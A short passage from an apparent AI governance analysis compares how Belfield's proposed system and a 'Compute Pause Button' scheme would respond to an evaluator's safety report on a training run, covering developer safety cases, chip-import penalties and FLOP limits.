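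Belfield's system would have required the developer to show that the run was acceptably safe before it began, so the regulator would already have the developer's predictions to compare with the evaluator's findings. If the regulator ignored the report, the agency could threaten the whole country's chip imports. That is a slow and very blunt penalty for one training run, and the agency would have trouble using it against the United States, where most of the leading chip designers are based. Under the Compute Pause Button, the report wouldn't stop a run below the FLOP limit. The expert panel could use it to argue for a lower limit, but the developer would probably finish training before governments adopted one.
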